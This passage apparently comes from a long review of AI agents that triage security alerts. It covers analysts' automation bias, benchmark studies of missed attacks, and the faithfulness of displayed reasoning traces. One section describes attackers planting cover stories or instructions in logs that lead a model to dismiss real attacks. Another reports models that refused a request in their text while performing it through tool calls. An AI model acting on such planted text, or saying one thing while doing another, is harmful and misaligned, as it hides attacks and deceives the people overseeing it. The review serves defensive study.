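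Analysts could also be influenced by a verdict they hadn't requested. When they asked what a command did, GPT-4 often pointed out suspicious behavior and recommended next steps. Singh and colleagues did not assess whether the answers were right or whether analysts acted on them, so the 4% figure shows what analysts asked for, not how much they relied on the replies.

Analysts reacted differently to apparent errors. One never used the tool again after getting two wrong answers in a row, while two others ran into errors and kept using it for months. Usage was also very uneven, with one analyst sending about 600 of the queries and 34 of the 45 analysts using the tool only lightly.

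### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It leads to two kinds of error:

- **Commission:** the person acts on advice that is wrong. An agent calls a large overnight transfer a backup, and the analyst closes the alert even though the destination address is unfamiliar.
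- **Omission:** the person misses something because the aid did not flag it. The agent's report covers one infected laptop, and the analyst never checks whether other machines contacted the same address.

In triage, bias can begin before the analyst has looked at any evidence. An analyst who sees the agent's verdict first only has to judge whether its account seems right, which is easier than working out what happened. The evidence that is easiest to check is what the agent selected, and anything that contradicts its account may be in a log that neither the analyst nor the agent has opened. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, relate this to people's well-known tendencies to anchor on the first suggestion they see, favor information that fits it, and avoid effort where they can.

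To measure automation bias, researchers need to know what the person would have decided alone. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, describes one method, counting the cases where wrong advice changed a correct first answer. By this measure, an analyst who misses an attack after wrong AI advice has not shown automation bias if they would have dismissed the alert anyway.

Beck and colleagues ran one of the largest experiments on what makes people accept bad suggestions. They recruited 2,784 US crowdworkers to read tables from company reports and judge whether an emissions figure, supposedly extracted by AI, was correct. The researchers had written the suggested figures themselves and planted errors in some. Half of the participants had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one wrong.

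The International AI Safety Report cites this experiment as evidence that people correct an AI less often when correcting it takes effort. The experiment does show this, but the participants who had to supply figures also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was no worse, at 68% against 66% for the others. In triage the two effects wouldn't cancel out, because one accepted wrong dismissal can do far more harm than several needless escalations. SOC procedures may also discourage analysts from overruling wrong dismissals, because approving a dismissal can take one click, while overruling it means investigating the alert and writing it up for tier 2.

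Some of the other results are just as relevant to a SOC:

- Participants caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts as a valid figure.
- People with a more favorable view of AI missed more errors. The researchers measured these attitudes and did not assign them, so something else about those people could explain the difference.
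- A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference.
- People who saw three wrong suggestions at the start were no better at catching errors later.

The first result suggests that reviewers will catch a triage agent's clerical errors, such as a mistyped address, far more reliably than its errors of judgment. An agent that mistakes data theft for a backup may have copied every detail correctly. Crowdworkers reading emissions tables differ greatly from analysts reading logs, but analysts probably also have difficulty spotting errors that take background knowledge to recognize.

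The evidence that time pressure causes over-reliance is less clear than practitioners assume. Thurner and colleagues' interviewees named it as a cause, but *Stuck on Suggestions* describes earlier findings as inconsistent and suggests that the effect depends on the task. The difficulty of verifying the output may also matter.

People also reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with members of the public on an identification task. Participants answered, saw advice, and could then change their answer. One group followed wrong advice at a rate of 9.0% and the other at 3.9%, but both were significantly more likely to reject correct advice. The experiment tested only errors of commission, so it can't show how often people miss what an AI leaves out.

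Expertise seems to reduce over-reliance on AI. In a review of studies on AI support for data analysis, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for this bias was much weaker when experts worked on their own kind of task. One likely reason is that experts can often decide from the raw data without the AI's recommendation. Results for experts still conflict, and Ziadeh and Knoche say too few studies test the people who would use the system.

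This is mildly reassuring about senior analysts who handle a familiar type of alert, but less so about newer tier 1 analysts. Analysts at a managed provider may also know little about a particular customer's network, even if they are experts on attacks.

### When explanations help and when they mislead

Explanations, often proposed as a remedy for over-reliance, can help if they make checking a verdict less work than reaching one from scratch. For example, if an agent escalates an alert because 17 of 95 antivirus engines flag a domain, and it links to the result, the analyst can confirm this in seconds. If the agent dismisses an alert because the traffic is "consistent with normal administrative activity", the analyst has to find out what is normal on that machine, which is most of the investigation. A busy analyst may accept the second explanation without checking it, and it may even make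 the verdict more convincing.

The fourteen-month university study shows how much ease of checking matters to analysts. The agent first reported the results of its lookups as text. Banstola and colleagues say the text was correct, but analysts were unwilling to accept it, and one insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. Analysts used the agent on only three tickets in the first four weeks. After the researchers added screenshots of each lookup, analysts used it on 105 tickets in about nine weeks. They also kept more of the agent's wording, though three tickets are too few for a proper comparison.

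The screenshots made it easy to confirm that the agent hadn't invented a result, but they did not improve its conclusions. The researchers measured how much of each draft analysts reused, not how carefully they examined the images, so greater reuse could reflect better checking, less checking, or some of both.

Many of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees wanted to see reasoning and sources so that they could verify an assessment. But one security engineer had noticed that a model can give sound reasoning even when its answer is wrong. In the case of the nightly backups, the transfers were large, encrypted and at an odd hour, which does fit data theft. An analyst who checked each step would find nothing wrong, because the error came from a fact missing from the model's information. Another interviewee warned that the sources a model cites aren't always reliable.

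Explanations like this can increase over-reliance because the analyst has done some checking and feels justified in being more confident. This can happen even if the explanation accurately describes how the model reached its verdict.

Experiments on AI explanations have produced contradictory results. Ziadeh and Knoche describe explanations that raised people's confidence in one system but made them doubt their conclusions in another. More detail doesn't reliably help, because some overloaded users defer to the AI and others stop using it. Beck and colleagues cite research in which misleading explanations made people perform worse even when the AI's suggestion was correct.

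### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Another approach is to withhold the agent's verdict until the analyst has reached their own. The analyst can then compare the two, and a disagreement gives them a reason to look again. *ContextBuddy* (2025), which describes an AI assistant for investigating intrusion alerts, reports from earlier research that delaying recommendations can reduce over-reliance but may also lead people to dismiss good advice, particularly experienced analysts who already distrust AI. The cadets and civilians in *What is Human in Judgment?* also answered before they saw any advice, and they rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. This is consistent with the earlier research, but it doesn't show that answering first caused the result.

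The drawback is that the analyst has to do the investigation, so the AI saves little time. A SOC could hardly work this way on every alert, but on the alerts where it does, it gains a record of what the analyst would have decided without the AI.

ContextBuddy is designed to present evidence for and against each type of attack and leave the classification to the analyst, without giving a verdict. Singh and colleagues recommend a similar design for investigations. With this design, analysts have no verdict to defer to, but they can still miss evidence the tool fails to select.

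An AI can also withhold its answer in only some cases. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) studied this with clinicians and found that it reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, the error SOCs fear most. A triage agent does something similar when it answers "uncertain". In the university study, analysts closed most of the agent's "uncertain" alerts as benign, often with good reason, so a SOC shouldn't assume the label will make people more suspicious.

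### What SOC analysts do when the AI is wrong

To measure over-reliance in a SOC, researchers need to know which alerts the AI got wrong and what analysts did with them. Most of the security studies described here lack this information. Singh and colleagues had no data on accuracy, and ContextBuddy's user study gave participants no verdict to follow. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes a controlled triage experiment with 25 cybersecurity students and 15 practitioners, but leaves it for future work because the researchers lacked resources and ethics approval.

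Banstola and colleagues compared the AI agent's verdict with the analyst's on 108 real tickets. The two disagreed completely on seven, and each time the agent said malicious and the analyst said benign. The researchers consider six of these to be judgment calls. The seventh was a clear error by the agent, which the analyst did not accept. The agent reported that a known piece of malware had been found on the machine, when the alert's reference section had only mentioned it as background.

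Analysts were therefore willing to overrule the agent when it called an alert malicious, but the published counts imply that they accepted all of its benign verdicts. The agent called 38 alerts benign, 40 uncertain and 30 malicious. Analysts agreed with it on 72 alerts, including 12 that both called uncertain, which leaves 60 agreements on benign or malicious verdicts. Analysts downgraded at least eight of the malicious verdicts, so they agreed with at most 22. At least 38 of the 60 agreements must then have been on benign verdicts, and the agent gave only 38 of those.

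All 38 dismissals may have been correct, since most alerts are harmless. But the same pattern would appear if analysts had stopped checking benign verdicts, and nobody independently reexamined the tickets to find out. Banstola and colleagues warn that the agent's reasoning had influenced the analysts, who therefore can't independently judge its accuracy.

Analysts showed some signs of doing their own work. They added their own screenshots to 51 of the 108 reports and filled gaps in the agent's evidence by hand on 12. They asked the agent to explain something only once. They were also a favorable group to study, because the SOC's managers gave access only to more experienced analysts to reduce the chance of missed errors. Novices might have behaved quite differently.

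A better test would give analysts some verdicts the researchers know are wrong, including dismissals of real threats. Thurner and colleagues suggest comparing junior and senior analysts under time pressure, with and without AI, while varying whether they see the AI's reasoning, sources or confidence level. That would show whether an explanation helps analysts catch a bad verdict or makes them more likely to accept it.

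### Loss of skill

Human review also depends on analysts remaining able to investigate without AI help, and evidence from medicine suggests they might not. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*, the safety report cites a study in which clinicians' rate of detecting tumors during colonoscopies was 6% lower after several months of working with AI assistance. The size of the effect may not carry over to security, since spotting a growth on a screen is a different skill from tracing an attack through logs, but the study suggests that trained professionals can lose some of their skill within months.

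For SOCs, the evidence consists mostly of what people expect to happen. One of Thurner and colleagues' analysts compared the problem to the decline of map reading and feared a generation of analysts who couldn't work without a model. Nath and colleagues see a related problem in how people enter the profession. Analysts need experience to supervise an AI, and they have traditionally gained it through the entry-level work that the AI is taking over. A SOC could therefore run out of people to replace its current experts, even if those experts keep their skills.

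Most analysts at the university SOC are students who learn by triaging alerts for a year or two. The managers reasonably kept the agent away from the least experienced analysts, but a SOC that automated all of its tier-1 work would give those students nothing to practice on. Formal training may not make up for that lost practice, since 57% of the 58 professionals Boughton and Reid surveyed in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in SOC Operations* had received none on AI.

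Analysts can also learn from AI. Some eSentire analysts used GPT-4 to study subjects such as authentication, and the CISO with the "impossible traveler" system said an AI training tool had made onboarding much faster. Neither example shows whether analysts became better at investigating without AI. A SOC could test this by regularly having analysts triage some alerts without AI and comparing their results over time.

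## How AI investigations reach wrong verdicts

Analysts can review an agent's work faster if they know where its investigations tend to fail. An agent reads the alert, chooses a query, reads the result, decides whether to keep looking, and gives a verdict. It can go wrong at any of these steps, and an early mistake usually carries through to the verdict.

### What can go wrong at each step

The agent may misread the alert. The university SOC's agent, for example, reported malware on a machine because the alert had mentioned that malware as background. After such a mistake, the agent bases all its later lookups on a false premise.

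An AI agent may also choose a bad query. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models 229 questions about 25 incidents from platforms that train junior analysts. Wrong commands were among the top three causes of failure for ten of the models. A faulty command often produces an error message, but a query can also run without errors and search for the wrong thing. Tsegai and colleagues describe an alert raised by an attacker who was trying one page address after another on a website. The agent searched for the page address named in the alert. The attacker had requested that page only once, so the search found only the original alert. Searching for the attacker's network address would probably have found the other requests.

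The agent may misinterpret the results it gets back. In one test, Jajodia and colleagues asked models which address was scanning a network. The weaker models chose the address that had sent the most packets, while the stronger ones looked for the pattern that a scan leaves. Some models also invented results.

The agent must also decide when to stop. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave up on 26% of the questions, and the small Llama 3.1 8B ran out of turns on 63%, often because it kept repeating the same commands. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest models in the test, gave up on fewer than 2%. Most of their failures were confident wrong answers, which they gave on 15% and 11% of the questions, respectively. This is progress, but the remaining failures are harder to notice because a confident wrong answer looks like a finished investigation. When an agent gives up, the SOC knows that a person has to take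 over.

An agent can have the right evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a simulated test of whether models can identify malicious employees, all ten models found both culprits, but eight also accused a man whom a phone scammer had tricked. An agent can also fail by not reaching a decision. Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* describes a test in which GPT-5-mini was the best model at spotting malicious cases but called every benign case uncertain. A SOC using it would still have to examine every false alarm by hand.

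### The ALERT-BENCH experiment

To find out which of these errors cause missed attacks, researchers need a test in which the agent must find its own evidence. Tsegai and colleagues built one, ALERT-BENCH, by replaying recorded logs from a four-day attack scenario through a working SIEM, which raised alerts on both the attack and routine activity. The agent starts with a single alert. It can search for related alerts, look up an address or user name in the logs, count alerts over a period, and look for unusual patterns. It must then dismiss or escalate the alert, and the software compares its verdict with a hidden label.

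The main test has 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack. Most of the 1,022 harmless alerts are successful email logins, generic network alerts, and notices of encrypted connections. The researchers had each alert investigated five times, organizing the investigation differently each time, for a total of 6,235 investigations. All of them used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from April 2025, and the same search tools. Some of the counts below were calculated from the published rates.

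| Approach | How it investigates | Attack alerts dismissed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticizes and revises its own verdict | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, choosing each after seeing the last result | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
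| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions before revising | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |

The simplest approach missed the fewest attack alerts and used the fewest tokens (the word fragments a model processes), about 5,000 per alert. Chain-of-Verification used about 33,000 tokens per alert and did worst. A SOC therefore can't assume that an agent that does more work on each alert is more accurate.

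Most of the missed alerts could have been caught. At least one of the five approaches escalated 199 of the 225 attack alerts, and all five missed the other 26. A SOC that ran all five and escalated every alert flagged by at least one would have caught 88% of the attack alerts here, but it would also have produced 143 false alarms and had to investigate every alert five times.

### Empty searches

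The researchers then reviewed the logs of all 6,235 investigations. The clearest pattern was that agents usually dismissed attack alerts when their searches returned no records. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts in those cases, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. The other three approaches each dismissed at least 88% when they found nothing.

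An empty result means only that one search matched nothing. The agent may have used the wrong time window or the wrong name, or the SOC may not collect the relevant log. Some attacks also leave no trace beyond the log entry that raised the alert. None of the five approaches included a check on whether the agent had searched widely enough before it treated an empty result as evidence that nothing was wrong.

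This pattern alone doesn't prove that empty searches caused the dismissals, since alerts with few related records may be harder to judge anyway. But a comparison of two of the approaches supports that explanation. On the 120 attack alerts where both Direct-Prompt and ReAct found records, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct escalated 79. ReAct did worse overall largely because it found no records much more often.

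A SOC might not notice the problem. Across the five approaches, agents dismissed 1,148 alerts after finding no records. They were right about 937 of them, because most alerts are harmless whatever the search returns, but the other 211 were attack alerts. In a SOC where attacks are much rarer, dismissing an alert after an empty search would look almost perfectly accurate.

Fixing this problem wouldn't prevent every wrong dismissal. In 391 of the 602 made across the five approaches, the agent had found at least one record and still closed the alert.

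### Self-review

In two of the approaches, the model then reviews its own investigation and can change its verdict. This review did more harm than good in both.

| Approach | Verdicts changed | Wrong verdicts repaired | Right verdicts broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | 95 | 16 | 79 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 157 | 25 | 132 |

Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification made triage worse in different ways. Self-Refine mostly turned dismissals into escalations. Its false alarms rose from 8 to 65, yet it caught slightly fewer attack alerts, 110 instead of 116. Chain-of-Verification turned 79 escalations into dismissals, and the attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67.

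In 74 of the 95 cases where Self-Refine reversed a verdict, the agent had found no new records since the original verdict. It was reinterpreting the same evidence with its earlier reasoning still in its context. A SOC shouldn't count a vendor's advertised self-check as a second opinion unless the check brings in new evidence or the vendor can show that it corrects more verdicts than it makes wrong. Newer models may be better at reviewing their own work, which would be easy to test by recording the verdict before and after the review.

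### Effort before dismissal

A wrong dismissal is harder to recover from than a wrong escalation, so an agent should investigate more thoroughly before dismissing an alert. But the five approaches made roughly the same number of searches before either verdict, with differences of at most 25%.

Four of the five also found fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. This partly overlaps with the problem of empty searches, because an agent that finds nothing tends to dismiss the alert. An agent that finds something alarming also has good reason to stop and escalate. But an average below one means some of ReAct's dismissals followed no successful search.

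### How a 40% miss rate can look like 99.96% accuracy

Direct-Prompt missed 40% of the attack alerts, but it would look fairly reliable if judged only by its dismissals, because 1,021 of the 1,112 (92%) were correct.

The gap becomes much wider when attacks are rare. Suppose 100,000 alerts arrive, 100 of them from attacks, and the agent has the same error rates as in the test:

- It dismisses about 40 attack alerts and escalates the other 60.
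- It escalates about 100 harmless alerts and dismisses the other 99,800.
- About 99.96% of its dismissals are correct.

The agent is no better than before at catching attacks. Its dismissals look better only because there are more harmless alerts to dismiss. A manager who checked a random 100 of Direct-Prompt's dismissals would probably find no mistakes.

### A system designed to make dismissal harder

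Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA to correct the problems they had found. It divides each investigation among three instances of the same model, with ordinary software running the searches:

- The Strategist chooses the searches and then commits to a verdict, citing the evidence for it.
- The Adversary checks that verdict against the evidence but can't see the Strategist's private reasoning, so it is less likely to repeat the same mistakes.
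- The Judge compares the verdict and the challenge with the evidence. It can decide the alert or ask the Strategist for more evidence, for up to three rounds.

The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. It can dismiss one only if there is a positive reason to think the activity is harmless or the investigation was thorough enough to justify closing the alert, and an empty search alone isn't enough. The software also keeps a permanent log of searches, results, verdicts and challenges.

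One alert in the test concerned a successful email login. The Strategist found seven logins to the account within three minutes, took this for an automated attack, and proposed escalating it with 95% confidence. The Adversary pointed out that there were no failed logins, that all seven came from one address inside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

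On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). It escalated 230 alerts (18.4%), of which only 12 were false alarms. It caught 86 of the 91 attack alerts that Direct-Prompt had missed and 23 of the 26 that all five approaches had missed. Each investigation cost about 11 cents and took 13 seconds, while Direct-Prompt cost under 2 cents.

### Which part of AIDA did the work?

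The debate between AIDA's agents doesn't explain the drop in missed attacks. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly dismissing a false alarm. It never overruled the Strategist to stop a real attack from being dismissed. Every investigation ended in the first round, so the Judge never used its power to ask for more evidence.

The Strategist therefore accounts for the whole reduction in missed attacks. A test on 300 of the alerts supports this. The Strategist alone caught 50 of 54 attack alerts, as many as the full system, and used less than a fifth of the tokens. Adding the Adversary and Judge cut false alarms from five to one.

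The Strategist probably does so well partly because of its instructions, which describe dismissal as the riskier choice and tell the model to try other searches when one comes back empty. They also warn that an empty search doesn't show an alert is harmless, and that in a scanning attack the alert itself may contain the only evidence. A SOC could add similar instructions to a single agent with almost no effort. Testing Direct-Prompt with them would be useful, because if it did nearly as well, most SOCs wouldn't need the rest of AIDA to reduce missed attacks.

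AIDA searched more before dismissing alerts (4.8 searches on average) than before escalating them (2.3). Searches that returned nothing were still a weak point. Only ten of its investigations of attack alerts had one, but those ten included four of its seven misses.

### How far the results apply elsewhere

The 3.1% figure is probably optimistic because Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA in response to errors on these 1,247 alerts and then scored it on the same alerts. They refined the instructions on 170 other alerts, but those came from the same attack scenario.

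They also ran AIDA on a second scenario, where it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts with two false alarms. It missed the alert about the page address that the attacker had requested only once. The result is encouraging, but with only 20 attack alerts, the true detection rate could plausibly be below 80%. The researchers report no results for the five simpler approaches on this scenario, so AIDA's advantage over them there is unknown.

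The mix of attacks matters even more. In the main test, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from web scanning, and AIDA caught 217 of those. Of the other five, it missed all three about an attacker looking for open services and one of the two about an attacker gaining administrator rights. Five alerts are too few for a reliable rate, and three of AIDA's misses had log entries identical to harmless ones apart from a time and a process number. A SOC would usually worry far more about an intruder with administrator rights than about someone scanning its website, but the test provides almost no evidence of how well AIDA handles such intruders.

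An attack can be detected even if some of its alerts are missed. The 225 attack alerts all belong to one campaign, and Direct-Prompt escalated 134 of them. An analyst who received those 134 alerts would very likely notice the campaign. A 40% miss rate is much more dangerous when an attack raises only one or two alerts, as a careful intruder's might.

The 18.4% escalation rate also doesn't predict an analyst's workload. It is high mainly because 18% of the test alerts came from the attack. If one alert in 1,000 came from an attack and the error rates stayed the same, AIDA would escalate about 1.3% of alerts, and only one escalation in 13 would involve a real attack.

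Accuracy also depends on the choice of model. On the 300-alert sample, the open model Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1 when running AIDA, but the much larger GPT-OSS 120B caught only 61% of the attack alerts. Gemma4 31B caught all of them, although more than a third of its escalations were false alarms. A SOC that changes the model behind its agent should therefore test the agent again.

### Is the difficulty in finding evidence or in judging it?

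Blackard (2026) notes in *From Alert to Evidence* that many AI tools summarize an alert or provide one set of observations, while an investigation usually requires more. Tests also vary in how much of an investigation they require, and models tend to score better when the researchers supply the evidence.

Jajodia and colleagues ran a separate triage test of 135 alerts, each with a recording of the relevant network traffic. GPT-5 caught 52 of 55 attack alerts and raised no false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 54 but raised seven false alarms. Even DeepSeek-Reasoner, which did much worse on the longer investigations, caught 51. These results look far better than those from ALERT-BENCH. The models and attacks are different, but one likely reason is that the agents didn't have to work out where to look. Within the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did worse on the longer investigations, where it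 answered about 82% of the questions in an average incident but got every question right in only 8 of 25 incidents.

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models search logs for evidence. It simulates eight attacks on a fictional company and asks models 589 questions that can be answered only by querying logs spread across 57 tables. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer can earn part of a point if it includes a useful intermediate finding. GPT-4.1, the model in ALERT-BENCH, averaged 0.338, while GPT-5.1 averaged 0.582 and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.606. The models never had to decide whether to close an alert, so the task isn't triage. But the newer models were much better at finding evidence in logs, so they would probably miss fewer attacks in ALERT-BENCH as well.

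*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with a team of specialized agents on investigations from working SOCs. The team system escalates an alert if any agent on the team flags it for escalation. On alerts that needed action, the team had an F1 score of 0.78, compared with 0.66 for the single agent. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The team took about two and a half minutes per alert, while the single agent took 45 seconds.

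This supports the idea that dividing up the work can help, but it doesn't establish how many attacks the team missed, because Wei and colleagues publish no separate recall figure. They report that false positives fell from 24.9% to 14.2%, but they define this rate using wrong predictions that an alert needs no action. Those would normally be wrong dismissals rather than false alarms, so it's unclear which kind of error fell. Several of the researchers work for Fluency Security, a security vendor.

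### A test with a late-2026 model

Most of the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested Gemini 4 in a simulated company modeled on Google's published descriptions of its systems. Detection software combined weak signals into alerts and sent the model each alert, along with up to 25 of the underlying events and information about the people and machines involved.

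Gemini 4 cut false alarms from about 33 a day to 3, but it also dismissed 21 of the 59 alerts that contained part of an attack. Some attacks raised several alerts, so Canale also counted whole attacks and found that Gemini 4 had dismissed every alert for 12 of the 39 that the detection software caught. Letting the model investigate with search tools reduced that number to 9 but tripled the false alarms.

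Gemini 4 received much of the evidence it needed but still missed almost a third of the attacks, which suggests that finding evidence may not be the main difficulty. One possible reason is that Canale filled the simulation with harmless activity that resembles attacks, such as emergency repairs and nightly backups. He also ran the model at a low reasoning setting, so it might do better at a higher one.

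Canale found no answer that cited an event missing from the material the model had received, so invented evidence did not cause the wrong verdicts. An analyst who checked only whether the cited events were real would have found nothing wrong with the dismissals.

Canale responded by limiting which alerts the model could close. In his full system, alerts with a high risk score go straight to analysts, and the model can dismiss the rest only if it reports at least 90% confidence. He also improved the detection software that produces the alerts. In three simulations, the software caught 127 attacks, of which 102 reached analysts regardless of what the model decided. Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25. It dismissed 109 alerts that showed attack activity, but every one of those attacks had raised another alert that was not dismissed. In three new simulations, however, it lost four attacks.

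In this study, one researcher simulated his own design with far more attacks than a real company would face. The result is still useful evidence that a recent model can dismiss many real attacks, and that a SOC can limit the damage by deciding in advance which alerts the model may close. Tests in working SOCs would be better evidence, but Ndichu and colleagues found that only a small share of the 87 core studies in their survey had run any.

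### Text that attackers write

An attacker can also deliberately cause a wrong verdict through the text in logs. Outsiders choose some of this text, such as the page addresses they request from a website. A traditional detection rule checks whether the text matches a pattern, but a language model interprets its meaning alongside the SOC's own instructions, so the wording can affect the verdict.

The best-known form of this problem is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in material it will read. Wei and colleagues list it as a risk for their system. In Canale's simulation, crude instructions never made Gemini 4 dismiss an attack. Cover stories, which gave the activity an innocent explanation, worked better. Gemini 4 dismissed 4 of the 28 attacks in this part of the test without a cover story, and one attempt at a cover story made it dismiss about a sixth of the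 other 24.

A false explanation planted in the logs can still mislead a model that has been told to treat everything in them as data, not instructions. The explanation is data, and an honest employee might have written the same words. The agent has to check it against a source that the attacker can't write to, such as the organization's own record of approved maintenance. If the agent has no access to such a source, it should treat the explanation as unconfirmed and not as a reason to dismiss the alert.

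Having several alerts about the same attack also helps. Canale directed cover stories at seven attacks in his full system, and all seven stayed in the queue. Gemini 4 closed two of the targeted alerts, but both of those attacks had raised another alert that the attacker couldn't influence.

ALERT-BENCH doesn't measure the risk that attackers will deliberately mislead an AI investigator. Its logs come from a dataset released in 2022, before SOCs had agents of this kind, so the attackers in it weren't trying to mislead an AI. Attackers who expect an AI to read their traces could raise its miss rates.

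## What a displayed reasoning trace is evidence of

In Canale's simulation, analysts would not have caught Gemini 4's wrong dismissals by confirming that the cited events were real, because that tests only one part of an agent's reasoning. An analyst who accepts the verdict after this check also accepts several other claims unchecked.

### Five claims in one dismissal

Take an invented alert. An employee's account logs in from Madrid at 9:02 and from Singapore at 9:47, which is too fast for any traveler. An agent investigates, dismisses the alert, and displays this reasoning:

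> The Singapore address belongs to a commercial VPN service. The account has logged in through the same service on 14 earlier days. Both of today's logins passed multi-factor authentication, and no suspicious activity followed. This is consistent with an employee using a VPN.

A VPN (virtual private network) sends a person's traffic through a server elsewhere, so an employee in Madrid can appear to be in Singapore. An analyst who finds the explanation convincing may treat five separate claims as one.

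| Claim | What it means for this alert | How someone could test it |
|---|---|---|
| The cited facts are true | The address does belong to a VPN service, and the 14 earlier days are in the log | Compare the trace with the investigation record |
| The search was sufficient | The agent looked wherever an intruder would probably have left signs | List the logs that the agent never opened |
| The facts support the verdict | An employee is much more likely than an intruder to leave these facts behind | Ask whether an intruder could have produced them too |
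| The trace reflects what produced the verdict | The agent dismissed the alert because of the VPN and the earlier logins | Change those facts and see whether the verdict changes |
| The verdict is correct | The employee made both logins | Phone the employee |

An analyst can usually use the investigation record to check whether the facts the agent cites are true. The record is less useful for judging whether the agent searched enough, because the analyst has to know what is missing. Suppose an intruder takes over a mailbox and sets up a rule that forwards mail to an outside address. The rule would appear in the mail system's log. If the agent looked only at login records, its remark that no suspicious activity followed would be true of those records, but the agent would have missed the rule.

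Even a complete set of true facts can fit both a legitimate login and an intrusion. Anyone, including an intruder, can subscribe to a commercial VPN. Passing multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, doesn't rule out an intruder either, because attackers trick people into approving logins.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects what produced the verdict. A faithful trace can accompany a wrong verdict. Suppose an intruder has been using the account for three weeks and made all 14 earlier logins. The agent finds them, mistakes them for the employee's normal activity, dismisses the alert for that reason, and accurately says so in the trace. The analyst could confirm every fact and still close an alert about a real attack.

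An unfaithful trace can also accompany a correct verdict. Suppose the employee does use the VPN, but the model dismisses almost every alert of this type and would have dismissed this one whatever its lookups had returned, so the VPN explanation played no part in the verdict. Dismissing this alert does no harm, but the same tendency does harm when somebody logs in from a non-VPN address with no history and the agent dismisses that alert too, with a different explanation.

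Faithfulness therefore matters most when a SOC wants to predict what an agent will do next. If the VPN and the earlier logins actually decided the verdict, the analyst can expect the agent to escalate a similar alert that lacks them. When the analyst is judging the current alert, faithfulness matters less than whether the agent looked in the right places and whether an intruder could have produced the same evidence.

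### Which text the analyst is reading

An analyst can learn different things from different kinds of reasoning trace. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This text can influence the answer because the model reads what it has already written as it continues. An explanation that the model writes after its verdict can't have influenced that verdict, although it may describe the reasons correctly. Users often see only a summary of the chain of thought.

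*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ranks four kinds of material by how close they are to the model's computation: internal activity first, then the raw chain of thought, then a processed version such as a summary, and finally the explanation in a report or interface. Information can be lost at each step. A summary may leave out hesitation and self-correction and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

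In the two-country alert, the raw text might include "I can't see the mail log, so I can't rule out a forwarding rule, but this is probably fine." A summary might reduce this to "No suspicious activity found," and the analyst would not learn from it that the mail log still needs checking.

According to Anthropic's developer documentation, users never see the raw chain of thought of its Claude models. They get a summary or, by default on many models, an empty field. According to an earlier version of the documentation, a different model writes the summary, and one older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, still returned its full reasoning.

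*Beyond Training* (2026), which compares vendors' documentation as of May 2026, reports that OpenAI also provides summaries and a count of the hidden words, and that Google displays a model's thinking beside the response in its Agent Studio console. It also lists a full-text setting for Claude, which conflicts with Anthropic's own description. Anthropic's account of its own product is more reliable, but the disagreement shows how easily a buyer could mistake a summary for the original.

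A company that builds a triage agent on one of these models may therefore never see the raw reasoning. The "reasoning" it displays in a ticket could be the provider's summary, or a report that the agent wrote after deciding. A SOC should ask the vendor which one its analysts are reading, since most research on faithfulness examines raw reasoning, and its results may not apply to a summary.

None of these texts can replace the investigation record, because a model's words and actions can differ. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models tools for handling sensitive data and tried to talk them into misusing those tools. In some runs, the model refused the request in its text but carried it out through tool calls. One model wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols while it queried clinical data and exported a document. There were still 219 such cases when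 the models were instructed to verify authorization first. These were attempts to provoke misuse, unlike ordinary triage, but a SOC that kept only the text would have recorded a refusal in each case.

### Early experiments with hints

To test faithfulness, researchers need to know something about what caused an answer. In the early experiments, they added a hint to a question. If a model changes its answer to match the hint, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers can check whether the model mentions it.

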